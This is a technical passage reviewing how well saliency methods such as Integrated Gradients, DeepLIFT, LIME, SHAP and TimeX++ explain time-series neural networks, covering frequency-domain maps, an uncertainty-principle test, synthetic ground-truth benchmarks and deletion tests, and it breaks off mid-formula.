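The information is in the bar's height, but one can learn little from a single height. To recover the filters, Kechris and colleagues fed in waves of many frequencies and found that the scores traced each filter's gain curve. This works well, but it requires a series of maps and a known amplitude. Since every score here equals the network's output, they could have plotted the outputs without using the saliency method.

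A mixture of the two waves is a fairer test of the frequency map. With ideal filters, the map would attribute the low-pass channel's output entirely to the 1 Hz wave and not at all to the 4 Hz wave, even though the signal contains both. In this case the map separates what the network uses from what is merely present, as it did for the added wave in the power example.

Even so, a single frequency map doesn't show that doubling the wave's height doubles this network's output but quadruples the power model's.

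### Do trained networks work this way?

The mechanism is at least easy for a network to find. Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, derived the effect of the ReLU on a signal's frequencies and then tried a network with one filter of only two weights, set at random and never trained. Its average output already differed between waves near 3, 5 and 10 Hz. The reason is that the squared gain of such a filter,

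$$b^2 = w_0^2 + w_1^2 + 2w_0w_1\cos(2\pi\xi/f_s),$$

either rises or falls steadily with frequency up to half the sampling rate, unless one of the weights is zero. Almost any random filter will therefore do, as long as all the waves have the same height.

They also examined a trained network that estimates heart rate from a wearable sensor. After its third and sixth convolutional layers, the signals had a strong constant component, as the theory predicts. This shows that the component needed for the averaging trick is present, but not that later layers depend on it. Another of their experiments is less useful. A network without ReLUs learned to tell the three frequencies apart more easily once a constant had been added to each input, but the constant was 1, 2 or 3 according to the class, so the network could identify the class from the constant alone.

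The closed form also applies only to a single wave. With several waves in the input, the constant that the ReLU creates depends on all their amplitudes together and is not a sum of separate terms for each wave. IG still divides the output among the frequencies, but each frequency's share may depend on what else is in the recording.

### An uncertainty principle for saliency maps

Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, looked for a general test of when a time-domain map is not enough. They started from a theorem about signals. Let $N_t$ be the number of nonzero values in a series of length $N$, and $N_f$ the number of nonzero Fourier coefficients. Then

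$$N_t N_f \ge N.$$

A series can't have few nonzero entries in both time and frequency. A single spike has one nonzero value but needs all $N$ frequencies, while a constant series needs only one frequency but is nonzero at all $N$ time points. *The uncertainty principle* (2020), a survey, traces this version of the principle to work by Donoho and Stark in 1989. Heisenberg's better-known version measures spread by variance instead of counting nonzero entries.

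*Uncertainty in time--frequency representations on finite Abelian groups and applications* gives a version of the following proof. Let $M$ be the size of the largest coefficient. No coefficient can exceed the sum of the absolute values in the series, and the square of that sum is at most $N_t$ times the series' energy $\sum_t |x_t|^2$. The energy also equals $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k |X_k|^2$, which is at most $N_f M^2/N$. Together these give $M^2 \le N_t N_f M^2/N$, and dividing by $M^2$ gives the bound.

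Saliency maps rarely contain exact zeros, so Rezaei and colleagues use a version of the theorem that tolerates small leftovers. They scale each map to a total energy of 1 and keep only its largest entries. If $\epsilon_t$ and $\epsilon_f$ are the square roots of the energy left out, and their sum is below 1, a series and its Fourier transform must satisfy

$$N_t N_f \ge N\big(1 - (\epsilon_t + \epsilon_f)\big)^2.$$

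Suppose $N = 500$, one time point holds 90% of the time map's energy, and one frequency holds 90% of the frequency map's energy. Both leftovers are then about 0.32. The left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is about 68, so the pair of maps breaks the bound. Their algorithm checks every combination of $N_t$ and $N_f$ and reports a violation if any of them breaks it.

To get the frequency map, they place an inverse Fourier transform in front of the trained model and apply the saliency method to the frequencies. They infer that if the two maps violate the bound, the maps can't be showing the same feature, and users should see both. If the maps satisfy the bound, they treat the result as inconclusive.

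### How often the maps break the bound

A controlled test used series in which a class could have its own shapelet of 20 time points, its own dominant frequency, or both. Half of the training series had only the shapelet and the other half only the frequency, so an accurate model had to learn both. Ideally, violations would occur only in test series that contained both features.

The table gives the percentage of test series that broke the bound, as a range over the two classes. ResNet, InceptionTime and the temporal convolutional network are all convolutional networks. DeepLIFT is a saliency method that compares a network's internal activity for an input with that for a baseline input. It did not run on the temporal convolutional network.

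| Model | DeepLIFT, both features | DeepLIFT, one feature | IG, both | IG, one | LIME, both | LIME, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0–2 | 98–100 | 98–100 |
| ResNet | 0–76 | 0–2 | 4–40 | 0–4 | 90–98 | 78–100 |
| InceptionTime | 8–78 | 2–44 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 90–96 | 64–94 |
| Temporal convolutional | – | – | 0–2 | 0–2 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer | 8–10 | 0–24 | 2–10 | 0–14 | 100 | 100 |

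The clearest result in favour of the method came from ResNet on the first class, where DeepLIFT broke the bound on 76% of the series with both features and on at most 2% of the controls. On the second class, DeepLIFT never broke the bound with ResNet. With InceptionTime, DeepLIFT also broke the bound on more than 40% of the series that contained only a shapelet. The fully connected network was at least 90% accurate on both kinds of control, so it must have learned both features, but neither DeepLIFT nor IG broke the bound on any series that contained both.

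LIME broke the bound on 64% to 100% of the controls, which reflects how LIME works more than how the models do. Its fitting procedure favours short lists of features, so its maps are sparse in every domain. Rezaei and colleagues used Captum's *Lime*, which by default, according to its documentation, fits a lasso regression to 25 altered copies of the input. A lasso sets most coefficients to zero and needs no more nonzero coefficients than there are copies. Under that default, the product $N_t N_f$ could not exceed $25 \times 25 = 625$, so any pair of LIME maps for a series of 1,000 time points would automatically break the bound unless one of the maps was empty.

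Rezaei and colleagues recognised the problem and left LIME out of their conclusions. They suggest adding up LIME maps from many runs with different random seeds. In their example, adding up 100 runs recovered the whole sine wave in the time domain, and the violation disappeared.

On real data the rates depended heavily on the task. With IG, the rate did not exceed 10% for any model on any classification dataset. For forecasts of Australian electricity demand the rates ranged from 39% to 95%, and for next-day share prices they were 100% with ResNet and InceptionTime but 0% with the other three models. The rates also depended on the saliency method. On the FordA sensor recordings, DeepLIFT broke the bound for every InceptionTime example. Of the other methods, only LIME ever broke it.

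Some of these rates may be slightly too high. In Rezaei and Liu's earlier experiments, the frequency input was half as long as the time input, presumably because they left out the mirror-image coefficients. If the later study counted frequencies the same way, the right threshold would be about $N/2$, and some borderline cases would no longer count as violations.

### A violation with only one feature

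The inference has a more basic problem. The theorem applies to a series and its own Fourier transform, and the two saliency maps are not such a pair. Rezaei and colleagues give this as the reason the maps can break the bound at all. A violation therefore proves that one map is not the transform of the other, but it doesn't prove that the model used two features.

A very small model is enough to show the gap. Let the model output the first sample and ignore everything else, $f(x) = x_0$, and give it a constant series of 500 ones. With a zero baseline, the time-domain map has a score of 1 at the first time point and 0 elsewhere. For the frequency map, write the first sample in terms of the coefficients:

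$$x_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X_k$$

In a constant series only $X_0$ is nonzero, so the constant component gets the full score of 1. The maps for this model, which reads a single number, highlight one time point and one frequency. The product of the two counts is 1, the lowest possible value, so the bound of 500 fails by the widest possible margin. Occlusion gives the same two maps.

Showing both maps may still be useful, because "the first value" and "the overall level" are different descriptions. But Rezaei and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model uses both features, notably when they discuss forecasts of pedestrian counts and temperature. In those forecasts, the time-domain map marks the last time step and the frequency map marks one frequency. A model that only copied the last value would give the same pattern whenever one wave dominated the series. The same goes for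 share prices, where repeating the last price is an obvious way to forecast the next day.

Plain gradients never broke the bound on any model or dataset. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that this is because the gradient uses no baseline. The full reason is that the theorem applies to gradients. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) shows that the gradient with respect to the frequencies is the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the input. For the model that reads the first sample, the gradient is a spike in time and flat in frequency, which meets the bound exactly. IG, occlusion and DeepLIFT also depend on the size of each component, so their time and frequency maps are no longer Fourier transforms of each other.

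Some violations may still reveal two features. In a dataset of adult and newborn pulse, heart and breathing signals, one map marked an odd local shape and the other marked the average level. Rezaei and colleagues then checked the data and found that the average levels of the two classes differed considerably, so the model had a second cue available. Their check is better evidence of a second feature than the violation that prompted it.

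### From worked examples to other networks

The power model and the first-sample model are counterexamples to general claims, but neither shows how often trained networks behave like them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers methods that are complete and that treat features separately when the model does, such as IG and SHAP. It proves that, for a class of models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the scores from these methods may do no better than random guessing at telling how the output responds when a feature changes. A positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. The proof doesn't depend on what the features represent, so the result also applies when they are frequencies instead of time points.

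The theorem is a worst-case result. Misleading pairs of models exist within the class, but the scores may be much more reliable for a particular trained network, and they are reliable for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on a precise question and then running the model many times on inputs chosen to answer it.

Rezaei and colleagues fed their trained models single sine waves with a little noise and recorded the response at each combination of frequency and amplitude. In the convolutional networks, a weak wave at a high frequency could have much the same effect as a strong wave at a low one. The formula $ab/\pi$ allows this, since a wave of height 2 with a gain of 0.5 gives the same output as a wave of height 1 with a gain of 1. The fully connected network and the transformer did not mix frequency and amplitude in this way.

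This finding also explains some of the unexpected violations among the controls. The synthetic series contained decoy frequencies unrelated to the class, but InceptionTime still responded to them at certain amplitudes. When DeepLIFT highlighted a decoy, it correctly showed the network's behavior, even though this contradicted the answer the researchers had built into the data.

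## Synthetic tests in which the right answer is known

In a synthetic test of saliency maps, researchers generate artificial series, plant a feature that decides the class, and train a network until it classifies new series accurately. They then check whether the saliency map marks the places where they put the feature. Real recordings rarely allow this comparison, because nobody knows in advance which time points the network uses. In any synthetic test, however, the network may not use the feature that the researchers planted.

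*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth". It can mean the features that determine the label in the data, or the features that change the model's output, even if the model has learned a spurious rule. A saliency map should explain the model, but planting a feature establishes only what determines the label. An accurate model must use some of the planted feature, but it might not use all of it.

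### When a correct map fails the test

In the benchmark that Ismail and colleagues published in 2020, a series can contain far more informative cells than a model needs to classify it accurately. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. In the simplest version, the cells contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The researchers added 1 to every cell in a central box for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The larger boxes cover more than 35% of the grid, so at least 875 cells carry information about the class. A model that averages $k$ of these cells gets the class right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 84% for one cell and 96% for three.

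The published results cover models with an accuracy above 95%, and a model could reach that accuracy using only three cells. A map that marked only those three would be completely correct but would cover less than half a percent of the box. Trained networks probably use many more, because each additional cell averages out some noise. Ismail and her co-authors acknowledge that a model might not need every planted cell.

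Cells outside the box can also help a model classify the data. In one of the benchmark's seven kinds of noise, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus a new random amount. The best possible classifier for this data is linear, with weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise and $\mu$ is the planted pattern. Within one channel, the weights are as follows.

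| Cell | Two steps before the box | Just before | First in the box | Middle of the box | Last in the box | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | −0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.91 | −0.90 |

This noise drifts over a range much wider than the planted 1, but it changes by less than 1 from one step to the next. The clearest sign of the box is therefore the jump at either edge, which a classifier can detect by comparing the values on each side. A gradient map of such a classifier would mark the cells just inside and just outside the box almost equally and leave the middle nearly blank. About half of its marks would count as errors because they fall outside the box. A trained network won't necessarily learn this rule, but if it did, its gradient map would score poorly.

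A model can also base its prediction on the absence of a signal. In some of the benchmark's datasets, the planted signal has the same value in both classes but a different position, for example early in one and late in the other. A model could use only the early window and predict the second class whenever the signal is missing there. For series in that class, a faithful map would mark the empty early window, but the benchmark's correct answer is the late one.

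### Right moments, wrong channels

Ismail and her co-authors combined ten layouts of informative cells with the seven kinds of noise, which gave 70 datasets. The layouts included boxes, which could be large or small and fixed or moving, and rare signals that occupied less than 5% of the grid. They trained four kinds of network: an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. They applied ten saliency methods, including gradients, Integrated Gradients (IG), occlusion and approximate Shapley values.

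They measured precision, the share of marked cells that were informative, and recall, the share of informative cells that the map marked. Cells with higher scores counted for more. They also replaced the highest-scored cells with fresh noise to see how far the model's accuracy fell, and found that a steep fall did not mean the map matched the informative cells.

The maps often picked out the right moments but marked nearly every channel at those moments. Suppose the informative cells form a box of 10 channels by 10 moments, and a map marks all 50 channels at exactly those moments. The map includes all 100 informative cells, so its recall is 100%. But it marks 500 cells in total, so its precision is only 20%, even though its timing is perfect.

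The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of saliency method did. Replacing the highest-scored cells reduced the ordinary LSTM's accuracy about as much as replacing random cells did. Recurrent networks like this one have a known weakness called vanishing saliency, in which the scores of early time steps fade because their influence has to pass through every later step.

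The remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, temporal saliency rescaling, scores moments and channels separately. It works with any saliency method and has three steps:

1. Set all channels to zero at one moment, compute the map again, and add up how much all its scores changed. This total is the time score of that moment. Repeat for every moment.
2. At each moment whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives a score for each channel.
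3. Multiply the two scores to get the final score of each cell.

The first step relies on what the maps already did well, and the second is meant to find the channels that they failed to separate. The procedure is slow because a 50 by 50 grid needs 50 extra maps for the first step and up to 2,500 for the second. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for the temporal convolutional network, where higher is better.

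| Method | Middle box | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Deep SHAP (DeepLIFT averaged over several baselines) | 0.344 | 0.288 |
| Gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 0.335 |

Rescaling raised the gradient's score by about a fifth on the middle box and by about half on the moving box. It also made the maps visibly cleaner for most methods, though not for SmoothGrad.

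These results show that the methods marked the wrong cells, not that time points lack meaning. The planted feature was a raised or lowered level in particular cells, which a map can point to, and the methods handled the time axis best. When Ismail and her co-authors flattened the same grids into one long single-channel series, the temporal convolutional network's maps became readable again. The maps were harder to read with two or more channels. The researchers call the mathematical reason for this an open question.

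### Labels set by frequency, phase or amplitude

Testing the critics' main argument requires data in which the class depends on a feature of the whole series. In *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), Schröder and her co-authors ran ten experiments on single-channel series made of sine waves plus a little noise. In four, the class depended on a shapelet one fifth as long as the series, placed at the start, near the middle, at the end or at random. In the other six, the class depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave. They tested each of these features once on series with a single wave and once on series with ten.

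They trained six classifiers and explained them with IG, DeepLIFT, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression. Two of the classifiers used saliency-guided training, a procedure meant to give cleaner gradients. Another, an LSTM with input-cell attention, could draw directly on inputs from different time steps, and its attention weights served as a fifth kind of saliency map. The table shows each classifier's accuracy in percent, where guessing would give about 50.

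| Classifier | Shapelet | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 85.4 | 97.5 | 51.6 | 99.8 |
| LSTM, saliency-guided | 82.4 | 90.8 | 53.5 | 91.6 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 93.1 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Convolutional network | 62.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 99.8 |
| Convolutional network, saliency-guided | 87.2 | 96.1 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 74.4 | 96.1 | 98.4 | 99.8 |

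Schröder and her co-authors conclude that the post-hoc methods gave no interpretable output when the class depended on frequency, phase or amplitude. Low classifier accuracy can't explain this for frequency and amplitude, since every classifier was more than 90% accurate on both. The classifiers were least accurate on shapelets, the one feature that a time-domain map should show well. Comparing map quality between shapelets and the other features therefore also means comparing less accurate models with more accurate ones.

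On phase, two of the LSTMs were hardly better than guessing. They had learned almost nothing that a map could have shown, so their maps should not count as failures of the saliency methods. The other four classifiers were at least 95% accurate, so their maps are a fair test.

Even for those four, phase may have had a specific location in the series. A single wave $A\sin(2\pi f t + \varphi)$ starts at the value $A\sin\varphi$, which doesn't depend on the frequency. An accurate model could therefore determine the phase from the first few samples without using the rest of the wave, and a map that marked only the start would be right. This might also explain the result for the ordinary LSTM, which has to carry information from the start of the series to the end, while the LSTM with input-cell attention can access the start directly.

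Frequency is harder to reduce to one place. No set of cells is the right answer for a frequency, so researchers can't calculate precision and recall as they would for a box. Schröder and her co-authors recommend looking at the maps and using two general scores: a faithfulness score and a sanity score, which compares maps by how similar they are. The researchers judged the maps uninterpretable partly by eye, and they did not ask other readers.

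Their finding is still consistent with the earlier calculation for a pure wave. If the maps in these experiments also highlighted crests and troughs throughout the series, the saliency methods may have been working properly. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the unit and mechanism claims than for the simpler claim that the scores are misplaced.

*What about the Latent Space?* also tests the methods on a real dataset, vibration recordings of ball bearings from Case Western Reserve University, in which the patterns that distinguish faults are already known. It presents these recordings as evidence of how serious the problem is in practice. The three classifiers reported for the dataset were between 98.2% and 99.9% accurate, so poor training, at least, does not explain the problem.

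The shorter workshop version, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, describes a "systematic failure" and gives frequency and trend as examples of latent features. However, none of the ten experiments in the longer article used a trend to set the class. The workshop paper also stated in 2023 that no existing post-hoc method could highlight such features. Methods that score frequencies directly have since changed that. Their approach is similar to one of Schröder's recommendations, which was to extract the relevant features first and explain the model in terms of those.

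### Newer explainers and planted peaks

Defenders of time-domain saliency can point to much better results from explainers designed for time series. One of the strongest is TimeX++, first published in *TimeX++* (2024) and extended by Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*. It looks for a part $X'$ of the series $X$ that is as small as possible but still sufficient for the model's prediction $Y$. In theory, this means minimising

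$$I(X; X') - \alpha\, I(X'; Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims. Computing these terms exactly is impractical, so TimeX++ trains neural networks to approximate the solution.

The first network gives every cell a probability of being important, and the method turns these into a yes-or-no mask. A second network takes the selected cells and fills in the rest to make a realistic series. During training, the model under study must give this new series the same prediction as the original. Penalties discourage masks that are too large or too fragmented, and filled-in series that don't resemble the data. After training, the first network produces a map in a single pass.

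The table shows how well three methods recovered the planted cells, again measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. TimeX++ is an improved version of the explainer TimeX.

| Dataset | Model | IG | TimeX | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqShapes | Transformer | 0.752 | 0.832 | 0.891 |
| FreqShapes | LSTM | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| FreqShapes | Convolutional network | 0.991 | 0.749 | 0.913 |
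| SeqComb, one channel | Transformer | 0.576 | 0.712 | 0.847 |
| SeqComb, four channels | Transformer | 0.330 | 0.688 | 0.759 |
| SeqComb, four channels | LSTM | 0.237 | 0.130 | 0.405 |
| SeqComb, four channels | Convolutional network | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.782 |
| LowVar, two channels | Transformer | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.947 |

TimeX++ scored about 0.9 or higher on FreqShapes and LowVar, but only 0.405 with four channels and an LSTM, so the difficulty with several channels that Ismail and her co-authors found remains. TimeX failed to converge in that case. Some of the drop from one channel to four probably comes from the larger grid, which has more cells that a map can mark by mistake.

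IG did surprisingly well for a general-purpose method from 2017. Its score on FreqShapes rose from 0.752 with the transformer to 0.991 with the convolutional network, although the data and the planted cells stayed the same. IG may have explained the transformer less well, or the transformer may have relied on cells other than the planted ones. Comparing IG's output with the planted cells can't show which is true.

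A high score doesn't guarantee a clean-looking map either. *TimeX++* describes IG as marking large areas of a FreqShapes example, and its own method as concentrating on the planted peaks. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on how the cells are ranked, so a map can do well if the peaks have the highest scores, even when much of the background has moderate ones.

All of these benchmarks plant features at specific locations in the data. Zheng and colleagues define the correct answer as a grid of ones and zeros, with one entry for every channel and time step, so it can only include features that occupy particular cells. FreqShapes contains rising and falling shapes, and SeqComb, going by its name, contains combinations of sequences. LowVar's name suggests stretches of low variance. Variance describes a stretch rather than a single time point, but a map can still mark where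 the stretch begins and ends.

Judging by its name, FreqShapes may also make the class depend on how often a shape recurs. Suppose one class has a spike every 10 time points and another has the same spike every 17. A perfect map would mark every spike in both, and an attentive reader might notice the difference in spacing. But the score measures only whether the map finds the spikes, so it would be the same whether the model counted them, measured one gap between them or responded to the overall rhythm.

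TimeX++ also makes an assumption that suits such data. Its penalty for fragmented masks adds up the differences between neighbouring probabilities, so it favours continuous stretches. Zheng and co-authors justify this by saying that meaningful features in time series usually form continuous segments. In the part of the framework that changes a series to obtain a different prediction, the penalty helped on FreqShapes but hurt on heartbeat recordings, where the important patterns lie in several separate places.

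The height of the planted feature also affects the results. *ShapeX* (2025), which presents a competing explainer based on shapelets, tested TimeX and TimeX++ on synthetic series with a short motif within a background wave. Both methods did much worse when the motif was no taller than the wave than when it rose above it. The paper concludes that they tend to mark outliers. ShapeX's performance was stable across both kinds of series, and in its best case its area under the precision-recall curve was about two and a half times that of the next-best method. These tests come from a competitor that chose its own data, but they are a reason not to assume that an explainer that finds tall peaks will also find less conspicuous shapes.

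The 2026 version of TimeX++ partly answers the mechanism claim as well. Besides marking cells, it can change their values until the model predicts a chosen other class. On FreqShapes with the transformer, it achieved the chosen class 97% of the time while selecting about 21% of the series for change. Such an example shows a reader which alteration would have made a difference and in which direction, which a map alone doesn't show. But a change confined to marked time points is an awkward way to express a change in frequency, which normally alters the whole series.

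### Ground truth from removing parts

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues remove one meaningful part of the input at a time and take the resulting drop in the model's output as that part's true importance. This is occlusion applied to whole parts, and it doesn't assume that the model uses whatever researchers planted. It is difficult to remove a part without creating an input that the model has never encountered. To solve this, they start with FunnyBirds, an existing dataset of artificial bird pictures in which combinations of parts such as beaks, wings and tails determine the class. They reduce each bird to a silhouette, trace its outline, and record the distance of each point on the outline from the centre. The resulting series has up to 1,251 time points, and a wing or a tail becomes a stretch of it.

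To remove a wing, they delete it from the picture and trace the outline again, measuring from the same centre as before. The model receives the outline of a wingless bird instead of an ordinary bird's outline with a gap. The original framework also includes birds with missing parts in the training data, so that such inputs resemble those the model was trained on. Removing a wing usually changes the length of the outline, which can shift later parts of the series, so the wing's measured importance may include an effect of that shift.

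The classifier, a linear model on top of many random convolutional filters, had to distinguish 47 classes and reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.63. Miró-Nicolau et al. argue that this modest performance does not invalidate the test. If the classifier makes a mistake because it relies on the wrong part of the input, removing that part will reveal that reliance. Because the test defines the truth by the model's behavior, a poor classifier matters less here than in tests against planted cells.

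Three measures compare the explanations with the measured importance. The similarity score scales both maps to a total of 1 and adds up the smaller of the two values at each time point, so identical maps score 1. A version of the area under the ROC curve measures how well a map ranks important time points above randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 corresponding to chance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the map's distribution of importance departs from the measured one. It ranked the methods in the same order as the similarity score, so the table omits it. RISE, the first method in the table, repeatedly hides random stretches of the series and gives high scores to points that tend to be visible when the output is high. T-SHAP calculates Shapley values for windows or regions.

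| Method | Similarity | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP, windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| T-SHAP, regions | 0.386 | 0.490 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.007 | 0.500 |

None of the methods came close to the measured importance. The similarity scores also make the methods look better than they are. If 40% of the outline mattered equally and the rest not at all, a map that gave every time point the same score would have a similarity of 0.4. Only RISE and LIME did better than chance on the ranking measure.

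Miró-Nicolau and his co-authors suggest that Kernel SHAP fails because it treats neighbouring time points as independent, and that a small set of background examples may also have hurt it. The cause may simply be that its map is extremely sparse. If the true importance were spread evenly over all 1,251 time points, a map that marked only nine of them would also get Kernel SHAP's similarity score of 0.007, even if those nine were well chosen. LIME's short lists of features similarly caused the violations of the uncertainty bound described earlier.

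RISE's success also deserves some caution, because the framework measures the truth by removing something and observing the output, and RISE works in a similar way. Shapley methods assign credit differently when parts interact. If a model can recognise a bird by either its beak or its tail, removing one changes the output little, so the framework counts both as unimportant, whereas Shapley values would divide the credit between them. A map may therefore differ from this kind of truth only because the two assign credit differently, without either being wrong about the model.

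The same framework gives little support to the idea that saliency works well on images and badly on signals. The best similarity score on the bird silhouettes was 0.380, lower than RISE's 0.522 on the outlines. The ranking measure was higher on the silhouettes, where LIME scored 0.932. Much of that score came from LIME's use of image segments, which separated the bird from the empty background but did not identify the parts that mattered. The two experiments used different models and partly different methods, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

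Every part in this test is still a stretch of outline, so the test covers only features that have a location, though the method could cover others. Researchers could filter one frequency band out of a series and measure the change in the model's output. This would provide a ground truth for frequencies, which a grid of planted cells can't. They would also have to train the model on filtered series, for the same reason that the bird classifier needs examples of birds without wings.

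## Tests that delete the highlighted points

In a real recording, nobody knows in advance which time points matter, so researchers usually check a saliency map against the model it explains. In a deletion test, they remove the time points with the highest scores and watch the output. If the model relied on those points, the output should fall quickly. In an insertion test, they start from an empty series and put the highest-scored points back first, and the output should recover quickly.

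Computer vision researchers invented these tests, and Schlegel and colleagues applied them to time series in 2019. They have become the main check when the correct explanation is unknown, because they need only the trained model and the map, and cost much less than asking experts to judge explanations. They also avoid a weakness of planted features, since they measure what the model responds to instead of what researchers put into the data.

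### A small example

The three time points around the tip of the heartbeat had the values 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3 millivolts, and the model was $f(x) = 0.5x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$. With a flat baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients (IG) gave them scores of 0.05, 2.4 and 0.3, so the second point ranked highest and the first lowest. Suppose deleting a point means setting it to zero. The table shows the model's output after each deletion.

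| Points deleted or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, highest score first | 2.75 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Deletion, lowest score first | 2.75 | 2.70 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Insertion, highest score first | 0 | 2.40 | 2.70 | 2.75 |

Deleting the top point removes 87% of the output, while deleting the other two barely changes it. The insertion row is the lowest-first row in reverse, because both procedures give the model the same inputs in opposite order.

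To compare maps, researchers reduce these curves to one number. A common choice is the degradation score, the average gap between the two deletion curves:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(q_i^{\text{low}} - q_i^{\text{high}}\big)$$

Here $q_i^{\text{low}}$ is the output after deleting the $i$ lowest-scored points, and $q_i^{\text{high}}$ is the output after deleting the $i$ highest-scored ones. In the example the score is $(2.35 + 2.35 + 0)/3$, or about 1.57. When the output is a probability, as it usually is, the score lies between −1 and 1. A score of zero means the order of deletion made no difference, and a negative score means the supposedly unimportant points mattered more.

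In *Time to Focus*, an early benchmark, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) ran an insertion test. They started from a line of zeros and recorded how many points they had to restore before 90% of a convolutional network's predictions matched the original ones. With IG, 11% of the points were enough on a heartbeat dataset, but the FordA sensor recordings needed 70%. Rezaei and Liu found that a frequency map was far more concentrated than a time-domain map on FordA. A model that relies on a frequency would explain both results, since a wave is spread across many time points. But a few scattered points on a line of zeros are also a very strange input, which alone could keep the model from returning to its original predictions.

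Another of their datasets has classes that differ by a single abnormal point. All twelve methods reached 90% agreement on it with only 1% of the points. A likely reason is that the network gives a nearly flat line the most common label, whichever points the map picks. LIME, one of the twelve, needed 90% of the points to reach 95% agreement.

### No natural "off" value

Deleting a point means replacing it with another value, and choosing that value is harder for time series than for images. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that even for images, where a black or grey patch seems an obvious choice, the ranking of saliency methods depends heavily on the replacement.

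Researchers often rescale a series so that its mean is zero. Setting a point to zero then gives it the average value, which a normal signal often passes through, so the model receives an ordinary value instead of a missing one. A long run of zeros is a flat line, which is itself a pattern and on an ECG looks like a stopped heart.

Deleting points also creates jumps. A 1 Hz wave of height 1, sampled at 100 Hz, never changes by more than 0.063 from one sample to the next. Setting the sample at a crest to zero makes the signal jump down by 1 and then back up by 1, and each jump is about sixteen times the largest normal step. A filter that detects fast changes will respond to these jumps, and the test will count the response as evidence that the crest was important.

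Training does not determine how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* describes two models that give the same outputs on all realistic data. Neither model uses a particular variable on that data, but one would respond to it on unrealistic inputs. All four gradient-based methods in the comparison, including IG, attributed importance to the variable in that model. Deletion tests can also mislead, because deleting points can create unrealistic inputs.

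One remedy is to delete the points from the training data as well and retrain the model. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which reviews this history for medical images, several saliency methods then did little better than a random ranking. But retraining produces a different model, which may have learned to use whatever points were left.

Others look for more realistic replacements, and Menadjiev and colleagues score each method twice, once with a neutral replacement and once with a regenerated signal. Choosing a replacement is also a problem for saliency methods that work by removing features. For SHAP on time series, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found that an average series worked better than zeros as the background.

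Forecasting sometimes offers a better replacement for deleted points, because many series follow a daily or weekly pattern. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster that first subtracts each channel's level and its learned cycle. It then selects a small share of the remaining deviations and bases the rest of the forecast on them. Deleting a stretch resets it to the usual pattern for that time of day, which is a realistic input.

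This choice of "off" value also limits what the explanation can include. The daily cycle may account for most of the forecast, but it can never appear among the selected evidence, because it remains after everything else is removed. Zheng, Cheng and their co-authors report that the model's built-in explanations beat gradient and occlusion methods in deletion tests. The model and the tests define a missing input the same way, which probably helped the built-in explanations.

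When no replacement is clearly right, researchers can at least try several. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes a classifier that represents each stretch of a series by its shares in a set of learned concepts. The paper's deletion test replaces those shares with zeros, equal shares or the average from the training data. Only the last two are valid sets of shares, because they add up to one.

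### Scores that depend on the class

The replacement value can also favour one class. A two-class model must label even a blank series. If it classifies blank series as "normal", then blanking out parts of a normal recording won't change the prediction, however well the map ranked those parts.

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in four standard datasets. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks and applied five saliency methods to 300 test series per class. They then deleted points 2% at a time until half the series was gone, replacing them with zeros, local averages, one of two kinds of random noise, the signal flipped in one of two ways, or constants from −2 to 2.

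Occlusion, IG and Gradient SHAP tended to have the best average scores, while plain gradients often scored at or below zero. Baer and her or his co-authors then subtracted a penalty for differences between classes. With two equally large classes, whose average scores are $a$ and $b$, the adjusted score is

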